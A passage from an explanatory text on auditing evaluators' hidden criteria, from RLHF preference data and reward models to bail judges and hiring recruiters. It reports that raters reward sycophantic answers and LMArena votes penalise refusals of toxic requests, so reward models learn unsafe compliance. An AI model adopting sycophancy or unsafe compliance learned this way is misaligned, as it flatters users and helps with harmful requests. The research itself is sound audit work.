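B wins by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would predict that about 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

B may still be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But B's win depends on including C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Developers can change whose preferences prevail by changing which answers they include. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 who favour A falsely rank B last, A wins with 120 points to 100 for C and 80 for B.

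Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80 users, who each lose 1 unit of value, and is worth 10 units to each of the other 20. Including it would produce a net gain of 120 units, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

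The researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that they could detect hidden context without knowing who the raters were. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, features of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness choices, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness choices, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop with combined data is a sign that something missing from the inputs was affecting the choices.

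The method cannot identify what the hidden context is. The researchers define hidden context to include random errors, so careless raters and raters with conflicting criteria can both widen the range of scores. Distinguishing the two still requires rater identities and repeated judgments.

### Criteria that every rater shares

An analysis of disagreement cannot detect a criterion that all raters apply equally. If every assessor at St George's had taken the same number of points off for a non-European name, the penalty would not have made their scores differ. In a random-slope model, τ would be zero for that feature. The average weight, β, would still show the penalty, but only if the model included names.

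Raters may partly share an unstated preference for sycophantic answers. Prolific scored the answers in the HUMAINE votes for sycophancy and found that an answer's odds of winning rose by 12% for each standard deviation by which it was more sycophantic than its rival, after adjusting for the general strength of the two chatbots. Comparing raters with each other would have missed whatever part of this preference they all shared.

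Quality checks can make a shared criterion harder to find. When Aspiring Minds prepared the training data for its interview software, it removed raters whose scores differed too much from the others', according to Teodorescu and colleagues. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove the only people who did not share the majority's criterion. An auditor should therefore examine the disagreements before anyone filters the data.

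If outsiders from a different profession or country judge the same cases, a criterion that the original panel shares may show up as a difference between the two groups. This works only if the outsiders don't share the criterion, and an auditor who doesn't yet know the criterion can't be sure of choosing the right people.

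## Searching for criteria nobody thought to test

Most of the tests described so far require an auditor to name a feature first, and comparing raters misses any criterion they all share. An auditor can instead start from the decisions, use software to find whatever predicts them, and then work out what the software finds.

### From two answers to a named feature

Movva and colleagues built a search of this kind for preference data. The features in their random-slope analysis came from it. It has four steps:

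1. **Turn the answers into numbers.** An *embedding* is a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's records how the two differ, but in a form no person can read.
2. **Reduce the difference to a few features.** An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. A *sparse* autoencoder can use only a few of its features for any one input, which tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable difference. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B has more.
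3. **Describe each feature and check the description.** GPT-5 read five pairs with high values and wrote a short description of what set the answers apart. A smaller model then used the description to judge which answer had more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the description only if these judgments correlated with the feature's values.
4. **Test whether the feature predicts choices.** For each feature, a regression estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

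The first three steps don't use the raters' choices. They describe how the answers differ, and only the fourth step concerns what raters liked.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish *measurable preferences*, which involve features that vary between the two answers, from *expressed preferences*, which involve features that predict the choice. If both answers in every pair were polite, the raters might care a great deal about politeness, but their choices would not show it. Similarly, if all of a company's applicants attended one university, its records can't reveal a preference for that university.

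Two datasets with the same instructions can measure different preferences. Raters for both PRISM and Community Alignment had to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model told to write four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. Finding no preference about environmental advice in PRISM would therefore be poor evidence that its raters had none. Developers can run the first three steps before they pay raters to choose between answers, and write new answers if an important difference is missing.

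### How much the features explain

To estimate how much the search misses, the researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on each of five datasets. They compared its predictions with those based on the named features, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which the rater picked A above a random pair in which the rater picked B. Guessing scores 0.5. The reward models averaged 0.766 and the named features 0.672. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. They captured most of what the reward model learned from LMArena's votes (93% of the gain) but missed most of what it learned from HH-RLHF (30%).

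Accuracy is probably part of what is missing. Embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The search also compares only the answers, without using the question.

Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they chose an answer. The search never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could check its features against them. Across 5,000 choices, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

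The gap between these figures is good evidence that the search finds things raters notice. But a third of random features also matched, which suggests that the matching was loose. It also ignored direction, so a rater's praise for an answer's list could match a feature described as "does not use lists". Explanations can only confirm criteria that raters state. The 40% without a match may include unstated criteria, vague explanations and mistakes by the search, and this check can't separate them.

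### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest effect on LMArena was a penalty of 31 percentage points for refusing the user's request. A refusal would win roughly 35% of comparisons with an equally long answer that complied.

Voters could reasonably mark down a chatbot for refusing harmless requests, so Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of the feature to check whether this explained the votes. They report that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer. The four examples in their paper are all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, so they are weak evidence of how voters treat a refusal to help with a crime. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, even after the researchers controlled for refusals.

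HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference, and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward model trained on these two would learn from contradictory labels.

The researchers then tested whether the feature identified the votes responsible for unsafe behaviour. A small reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose the safe answer in 8.9% of cases on a standard test, where guessing would have scored 25%. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while changes in its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

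This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect on the model. It shows that the model had learned much of its preference for unsafe answers from a small set of votes. It does not show why people voted that way, and a reversed label reflects the researchers' judgment instead of the voter's.

The same votes also affect LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

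### A misleading penalty on environmental advice

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. General hostility to sustainability is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. An auditor who saw only the feature's name and effect size could still conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment.

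Movva and colleagues conclude from the pairs of answers that raters were rejecting advice that had little to do with the question. A user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got one answer about tuxedos and another about renting or buying second-hand clothes to protect the environment. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice on choosing a host that used renewable energy.

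The search could not have found this by itself because it doesn't take the question as input. None of its features can represent irrelevance to the question, so a dislike of irrelevant advice looks like a dislike of the topic. A reward model trained on these choices could make the same mistake and penalise environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty, however. Its size varied significantly with raters' political views and country, which suggests that some raters were also responding to the topic.

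### Asking a language model to propose principles

A search can also be done without embeddings. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give a language model a pair of answers, tell it which one the rater chose, and ask for principles that would explain the choice. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. The inverse method tries to recover such a list from the judgments.

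The model proposes several principles for each pair. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant. The method keeps principles that predict the raters' choices and drops those that rarely apply.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial choices that followed rules they had set, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The resulting principles often closely matched the rules. The researchers also reversed the human choices in a real dataset. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices by default, but 66% when it followed principles derived from 65 other pairs. The method can therefore recover preferences that differ from the language model's own.

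To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 choices, picked out the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 choices. The table shows how often each principle correctly predicted the choice where it applied, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets.

| Principle: choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
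| uses a numbered list | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The wording of the first principle is misleading. Hardly any dataset could contain an overly long answer in 97% of its pairs, so the language model was probably just picking the longer answer in each pair. If so, people chose the longer answer 57% or 58% of the time, which doesn't mean they liked excessive length.

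A model that is shown which answer won can invent a plausible reason, as people do when they explain their own choices. Testing the principles removes those that don't predict other choices, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles may still fit the same data equally well.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly, and none captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But on one safety dataset, the principles predicted choices better than the features did when both sets were in the same regression. The methods therefore complement each other, and asking for principles also works with a few dozen pairs, too few to train a sparse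 autoencoder.

### Patterns written as code

A language model can interpret the same verbal description slightly differently each time it applies it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, avoid this by having a language model write each proposed pattern as a line of code that is true or false of a text. The code might check whether an answer contains an apology or has more than five list items. The model doesn't see the labels when it proposes patterns. *UNMASK* then keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

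The next stage checks whether a trained model uses the pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while trying to preserve the meaning, and the program measures whether the trained model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern in the training data is that the word "never" makes the label "contradiction" more likely. Of the ten patterns that best predicted the labels, one model depended on nine and the other on six. Neither depended on a pattern that multiplied the odds of one label by ten, so a strong pattern in the labels doesn't prove that a model has learned it.

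They also applied the first stage to RewardBench 2, a set of answers for testing reward models, but did not check whether any reward model used the patterns. In the safety questions, essentially every answer containing an apologetic refusal had the same label. A safety test may be meant to reward refusals, so this isn't necessarily a bias. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 patterns survived. Either no superficial feature predicted those labels, or the code couldn't express the features that did.

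Code is suited to criteria such as length, wording and formatting. It can't easily express condescension or a weak argument, so *UNMASK* would miss a rater's response to either. The edits can also have side effects, like those RATE corrects for in its rewrites. When several patterns occur together, the program usually removes them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

### What judges saw in a mug shot

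The most thorough search of this kind examined judges instead of raters. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and by law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

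"Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation" compares two algorithms that predict whether judges will jail defendants before trial. One was trained on records such as the charge and previous convictions, and the other only on the arrest photograph. Depending on the measure, the photograph alone accounted for 27% to 45% of what the two algorithms could predict together. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail, based on the photograph, 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Sex, age, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier psychological research and people's guesses about who would be jailed together explained only 22% of the variation in the photograph algorithm's predictions.

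The researchers could not easily tell what else the algorithm had picked up, because any two real faces differ in many ways. They trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots, then used it to alter an artificial face gradually until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. In one pair, the two versions had predicted chances of 13% and 41% but were otherwise as similar as the method could make them.

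To avoid reading their own ideas into these faces, the researchers showed pairs of them to 54 people, who guessed which face the algorithm predicted a judge would jail and then learned the answer. Accuracy started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% described how well groomed the person looked. The researchers then had another 343 people rate the real mug shots for grooming to check whether the description applied to actual defendants.

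The researchers repeated the search with grooming held roughly constant, and a new group of people named a second feature, a heavy or rounded face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and they jailed those with the heaviest faces 7 percentage points less often than those with the thinnest. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised that either feature influenced judges.

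The named features leave much of what the algorithm found unexplained. Grooming alone accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, compared with about 20% for the defendant's sex, though noisy ratings may have lowered the figure for grooming.

Judges might be using faces as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that, for risk to explain the whole effect, a one-point rise in the photograph algorithm's prediction would have to correspond to a 1.14-point rise in the risk of rearrest. Among released defendants, the rise was 0.61 points. Nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong for them as for released defendants to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

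They do not claim that grooming or a heavy face causes judges to release people, because judges hear statements in court that the algorithm lacks, and these may be related to a defendant's appearance. In a laboratory experiment, members of the public played the judge and saw faces that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants jailed the less well-groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often, which shows that these features affected the public's decisions but does not establish that they affect judges' decisions.

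### Checking what a search finds

A search tests many features, so some will predict decisions by chance. With 400 principles, about 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if raters chose at random. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of features. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena, where the threshold fell to 0.0023 and 7 of 22 features passed. Another is to keep some data out of the search. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted their paper, then repeated the analysis on them and got similar results. In a large dataset, however, even small effects pass a strict threshold, so an effect's size is a better guide to its importance. In Community Alignment, for example, 29 of 31 features passed.

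A feature's description may also fit it poorly. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset had a description that passed the check, and the average correlation between descriptions and features was 0.33. The 31-point penalty was estimated for the autoencoder's feature, which may include more than refusals. To check this, an auditor can have a language model mark refusals in a sample of pairs and repeat the regression with those marks. Reading pairs with high, low and middling values of the feature also helps, as the sustainability example shows.

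Even an accurate description of a feature shows only that the feature correlates with raters' choices. A reward model can learn the feature whether or not it influenced the raters, so the auditor has to find out both what people respond to and what the model has learned. The right follow-up depends on which alternative explanation is most plausible.

| What the search found | What else could explain it | Follow-up test |
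|---|---|---|
| LMArena voters mark down refusals | Many of the refused requests were harmless | Sort the requests into harmful and harmless, and compare the votes |
| Raters mark down environmental advice | The advice was off topic | Add the same advice to answers where the question calls for it and where it doesn't |
| Raters choose longer answers | Longer answers contain more information | Pad answers without adding information |
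| Apologetic refusals predict the label in a safety test | The test is meant to reward refusing | Remove the apology but keep the refusal, and see whether a reward model's score changes |
| Judges jail badly groomed defendants more often | Something said in court goes with poor grooming | Show judges the same case files with randomly altered photographs |

The first test can use existing votes. The others are counterfactual audits, and those that concern people need new judgments. An auditor with a limited budget should start with features that have large effects and that nobody would defend as stated criteria.

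## Telling an evaluator's bias from unstated expertise

Some unstated criteria that look indefensible turn out to reflect knowledge. Suppose a company tells a recruiter to choose software engineers by their test scores, and an audit finds that the recruiter favours fluent speakers among applicants with equal scores. The recruiter may have learned from experience that fluent speakers work better with clients. Or the recruiter may feel more at ease with them, or mistake an accent for a lack of ability. A model trained on these choices will also favour fluent speakers, and the company has to decide whether to keep that preference.

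### One set of decisions, many explanations

Studying more of the recruiter's decisions can't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to work out what the person wants. They describe a person as a goal R and a *planner*, which turns the goal into decisions and includes the person's skills, habits and mistakes. A goal and a planner fit the observed decisions if the planner produces those decisions when given the goal, and for any goal, there is a planner that does.

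| What the recruiter wants | How the recruiter pursues it |
|---|---|
| Good engineers | Correctly treats fluency as a sign of good work |
| Good engineers | Wrongly treats fluency as a sign of good work |
| Good engineers who are also fluent speakers | Chooses perfectly |
| The opposite of that | Makes the worst possible choice every time |
| Nothing | Follows a habit |

The perverse recruiter is the strangest of these, but fits as well as the others. Suppose R gives 1 point for hiring the more fluent of two equally skilled applicants and 0 for hiring the other. A recruiter who pursues R perfectly hires the more fluent applicant. Under the opposite goal, −R, the same two choices are worth −1 and 0. A recruiter who pursues −R perversely, always choosing the lowest value, chooses −1 and so hires the same person.

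Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right, because very different explanations can be almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Turning the perfect recruiter into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. A few extra lines can also remove the goal from any program that uses one to reproduce the recruiter's decisions, while keeping the decisions the same. The new program describes a recruiter who wants nothing and follows a rule, and it is never much longer than the shortest explanation.

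Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of the argument because a long explanation may still be the shortest one that fits, particularly if it describes what really goes on in the recruiter's mind. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

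### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about goals and rational behaviour that they did not learn from observation. A model given such assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examine which assumptions would be enough. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the perverse recruiter, who might be perverse in every task. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

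Assuming that the recruiter is competent rules out the perverse recruiter, but it can make consistent mistakes look like goals. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who allows only for random errors can't tell that the student underestimated the work. Similarly, a recruiter who consistently overrates fluent speakers would seem to want fluency for its own sake.

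Tasks with a known goal can help an auditor tell bias from expertise. For example, the auditor could have the recruiter listen to recordings of people the company hired some years ago, and pay for each correct guess about who did well. If the recruiter still favours fluent speakers, the preference probably comes from a belief about their work. If the preference disappears, it was probably a matter of taste. This assumes that the recruiter cares about the payment and judges the recordings much as they would judge applicants.

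Software that tries to learn biases in this way has had mixed results. Shah and colleagues tested it on simulated agents in simple navigation tasks. Learning an agent's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to model the agent's planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred goal. But in its experiments, the inferred goals consistently became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to people's real behaviour.

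### Checking a criterion against later results

A recruiter can sincerely believe that fluent speakers do better work and still be wrong. An *outcome test* checks the belief against a later result that the evaluators did not decide, such as how many faults customers find in an engineer's code. The company supplies the goal by choosing the result, so nobody has to infer it from the recruiter's behaviour. The test has four steps:

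1. Choose the result before looking at the data.
2. Collect it for as many applicants as possible, including rejected ones if it exists for them.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the result from the stated and unstated criteria together.
4. Compare the weights in this regression with the weights the evaluators used.

In the notation used earlier, the recruiter's decisions follow a·s + b·u, where s is the test score and u is fluency. The regression in step 3 estimates

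result = c·s + d·u + error

If d is close to zero, fluency adds no predictive information beyond the test score. The regression must include the score, because otherwise the score's predictive power may be attributed to fluency.

An unstated criterion can be partly expertise and partly bias. Suppose the recruiter gives fluency half the weight of the test score (b/a = 0.5), while the regression on results gives c = 0.4 for the test score and d = 0.1 for fluency. Fluency carries some information but deserves only a quarter of the test score's weight, so the company could keep fluency as a criterion and halve its weight.

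### When a copy beats the person it copies

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a model of evaluators can often predict results better than the evaluators do, because it applies their criteria more consistently. Developers might take the simpler approach of checking whether their model outperforms the evaluators, but they would learn little about whether the criteria are sound.

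Goldberg had judgments of 861 patients from 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. He used policy capturing, fitting a regression to each psychologist's judgments without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared each psychologist's judgments and the corresponding model's predictions with the diagnoses.

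| Source of the judgments | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72% of the time.

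In his data, a typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of 0.77 with the model's predictions, which in turn had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses. If the psychologist had known nothing beyond what the model captured, the correlation between judgments and diagnoses would have been 0.77 × 0.31, or about 0.24. It was actually 0.28, so the psychologists had some skill that a weighted sum of the scores could not express. The models left out that skill, which had added about 0.04 to the correlation, but they also removed the psychologists' inconsistency, which had lowered it by more.

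A model can therefore outperform its evaluators while copying their mistakes. Like the program at St George's, it removes the noise e and keeps the weight b. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. The gap between 0.31 and 0.46 shows how much the psychologists' weights could have improved, and removing the noise did not correct them. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges if each predictor already pointed in the right direction, so beating the judges is poor evidence that a model has learned their expertise.

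The psychologists saw only questionnaire scores, so the study does not test what they might have learned by meeting a patient. The diagnoses were also human judgments. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the diagnoses in the others may have drawn on the questionnaire. The typical model did better than the typical psychologist in two of those three samples and worse in the third.

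### Results that exist only for the people selected

Goldberg had a diagnosis for every patient, but a company usually sees people's work only if it hires them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) calls this the *selective labels problem*, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

Suppose 100 fluent and 100 less fluent applicants have the same test score. The recruiter hires 80 of the fluent ones and 20 of the others. The recruiter chooses those 20 for some impressive quality that the company's records omit.

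| | Hired | Did well | Rejected | Would have done well: case 1 | Would have done well: case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 80 | 44 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Less fluent | 20 | 16 | 80 | 34 | 14 |

The company's records are identical in both cases. Among the people hired, 55% of fluent speakers did well, compared with 80% of the others, so an outcome test would suggest that fluency is a bad sign. But in case 1, half of each group would have done well, so fluency makes no difference. In case 2, 50% of fluent speakers and 30% of the others would have done well, so fluency is a good sign and the recruiter was right to use it.

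There are several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- The company can hire a few rejected applicants at random. Out of 20 less fluent ones, it would expect eight or nine to do well in case 1 and three or four in case 2. Cowgill's coin flip served the same purpose.
- If chance decides which evaluator handles a case, an auditor can compare strict evaluators with lenient ones, whose choices reveal results for people the strict ones would have rejected.
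- A result may exist for rejected applicants elsewhere, such as in their later careers at other companies.
- An auditor can estimate the missing results from those of similar people who were selected, as Li, Raymond and Bergman did, but not here, where the recruiter used information missing from the records.
- An auditor can report the full range of possibilities. In the example, between 44% and 64% of all fluent applicants would have done well, and between 16% and 96% of the others. The ranges are too wide to settle the matter, but they show how little the records establish.

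### Bail judges and an algorithm

Like the mug-shot study, the best-known attempt to deal with selective labels concerns whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

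In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 do. An auditor takes the lenient judge's 900 and has the algorithm jail the 100 it considers riskiest. If 30 of those 100 had committed crimes, the algorithm jails as many people as the strict judge, but 60 of the people it releases commit a crime instead of 72. The auditor knows the actual outcome for all 900 because the lenient judge released them.

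In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The figures are less certain than a comparison confined to released defendants, because they rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

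Judges can see and hear things in court that the algorithm can't, which should have given them an advantage if they had used that information well and consistently. The result therefore counts against the view that judges' unstated criteria are, on the whole, expertise. Some of those criteria may still be informative, but judges may give them too much weight or apply them too inconsistently to benefit. Judges may also care about things the algorithm wasn't predicting, which is why the separate results for violent crime and racial disparities matter.

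Judges also differ from one another. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That figure is a minimum, so other judges may make such mistakes too.

### An AI assessment and later careers

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University working paper, avoided part of the selective-labels problem by following applicants' careers at any employer. The researchers advertised jobs in programming, web design and content creation in the United States. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool both scored recorded interviews from about a thousand applicants. A year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the applicants, including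 low-scoring ones, so the results were not limited to people the recruiters liked.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely each result was when a score was one standard deviation higher. In the last two columns, the regression includes both scores, so each figure shows what one score adds to the other.

| Result after a year | AI score alone | Recruiters' score alone | AI score, with both included | Recruiters' score, with both included |
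|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| In work, among those previously unemployed | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

The AI scores predicted all three results better than the recruiters' scores did, though neither predicted much. The AI score explained 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%. With both scores in the regression, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level for the two employment results. The difference was clearer for seniority, but the researchers had not planned that measure in advance, and some applicants may have held senior jobs already.

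The recruiters ranked men higher than the AI did, and Black and Hispanic applicants lower. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. If the recruiters' additional criteria had reflected expertise about employability, using their scores alongside the AI's should have improved the prediction. For getting a new job or role, the improvement was 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the recruiters' scores may still make a modest contribution. This tests their scores as a whole and can't isolate any preference for men.

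The tool's developers had trained it on ratings of earlier interviews, with two or three human experts scoring each answer. As in Goldberg's study, consistency and the averaging of several people's views may explain much of its advantage. Avery and colleagues also found signs that the recruiters were inconsistent. The recruiters' scores drifted over the day, and their scores for later questions correlated at more than 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The recruiters also heard or watched the applicants and could react to an accent or a face, while the AI read only transcripts. The study does not separate these explanations.

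The study involved only four recruiters, so it is weak evidence about recruiters in general. Selection also remained at an earlier stage, because only about 40% of the people invited to record an interview did so. Whether an applicant found a new job depended partly on other employers, who may have unstated criteria of their own.

### Results that carry the same bias

An outcome test can mistake bias for expertise if the people who record the outcome share the evaluators' preference. Suppose an engineer's work depends only on the skill that the skills test measures, but managers give fluent speakers 5 extra points in performance reviews. A regression of reviews on test scores and fluency will show a 5-point effect of fluency. The recruiter's preference for fluent speakers will then look well founded, and a model trained on the reviews will learn it.

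*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a case where both the decision and the result were ratings. An admissions committee's ratings of students correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them, and explained a quarter as much of the variation in those later ratings as a linear model did. If the faculty shared some of the committee's tastes, even 0.19 overstates how well the committee recognised ability. But the comparison covers only admitted students, which tends to lower the correlation.

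Arrest records raise a similar difficulty. If police arrest members of one group more readily, group membership will predict arrest even where behaviour is the same. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions instead, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. But convictions miss undetected crimes and those that never lead to a guilty verdict. They may also reflect some of the same bias, since people whom the police arrest more often have more chances to be convicted.

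A company can compare several measures of job performance recorded by different people. If fluency predicts managers' reviews but not the number of faults in an engineer's code, the managers may share the recruiter's taste for fluent speakers, or fluency may help with teamwork, which a count of faults does not measure. Reviews of written work by people who have never heard the engineer speak would help to separate these explanations, although they would not measure teamwork either.

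### Criteria that predict well but are unacceptable

A criterion can pass an outcome test and still be unacceptable. Suppose prejudiced customers buy less from salespeople with foreign accents. Accent will then predict sales, even if every sale is recorded accurately. An employer who selects on accent puts applicants at a disadvantage because of the customers' prejudice. In many countries, the law forbids rejecting people because of their ethnic origin, however well it predicts profits, and selecting on accent can have much the same effect.

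Even a legitimate need may not justify the criterion that evaluators use. The appointments committees that Lowry and Macpherson described could have used a language test instead of screening out foreign names. A test would not have excluded the doctors who spoke good English. Similarly, a company whose engineers must deal with clients can ask applicants to explain a technical problem, then score how well a listener understands them instead of how fluent they sound.

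## Choosing the tests and acting on what they find

An outcome test can show whether a criterion predicts good results, but not which criteria to examine or who applied them. Every other test has gaps too, so an auditor normally needs several.

| Test | What it needs | What it can find | What it cannot see | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated against revealed criteria | Many decisions by each identified evaluator, with the features recorded | The weight each evaluator gave each recorded feature | Features nobody recorded | A stated criterion seems to have too much weight because it correlates with a missing feature |
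| Counterfactual audit | Control over the inputs | Whether changing a named feature changes the decision | Features nobody thought to change | The edit also changed something else, such as spelling or presumed social class |
| Rater disagreement | Rater identities, and several judgments of the same cases | Criteria that only some raters use | Criteria that all raters share | Carelessness or leniency looks like a different criterion |
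| Open-ended search | Usually thousands of decisions, with the full text or image | Features nobody had named | Features that don't vary in the data or that the software can't represent | A feature predicts decisions by chance, or because it accompanies the real cause |
| Outcome test | A later result that the evaluators did not decide, ideally for rejected cases too | Whether a criterion deserves weight | Whether evaluators or the model use it | A useful criterion looks worthless because the records cover only the people selected |

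### Five tests on the same essays

Suppose twenty teachers mark 6,000 essays out of 100, one teacher per essay, and their school district trains a model on the marks. The marking instructions mention only argument and evidence, but every teacher also adds 2 points for each extra 100 words, and eight of the twenty add 5 points for formal vocabulary. Because the district assigned the essays at random and didn't tell the model who marked which, the model adds the average across teachers, which is 2 points per extra 100 words and 2 points for formal vocabulary (40% of 5), although each teacher adds either 5 points for vocabulary or none.

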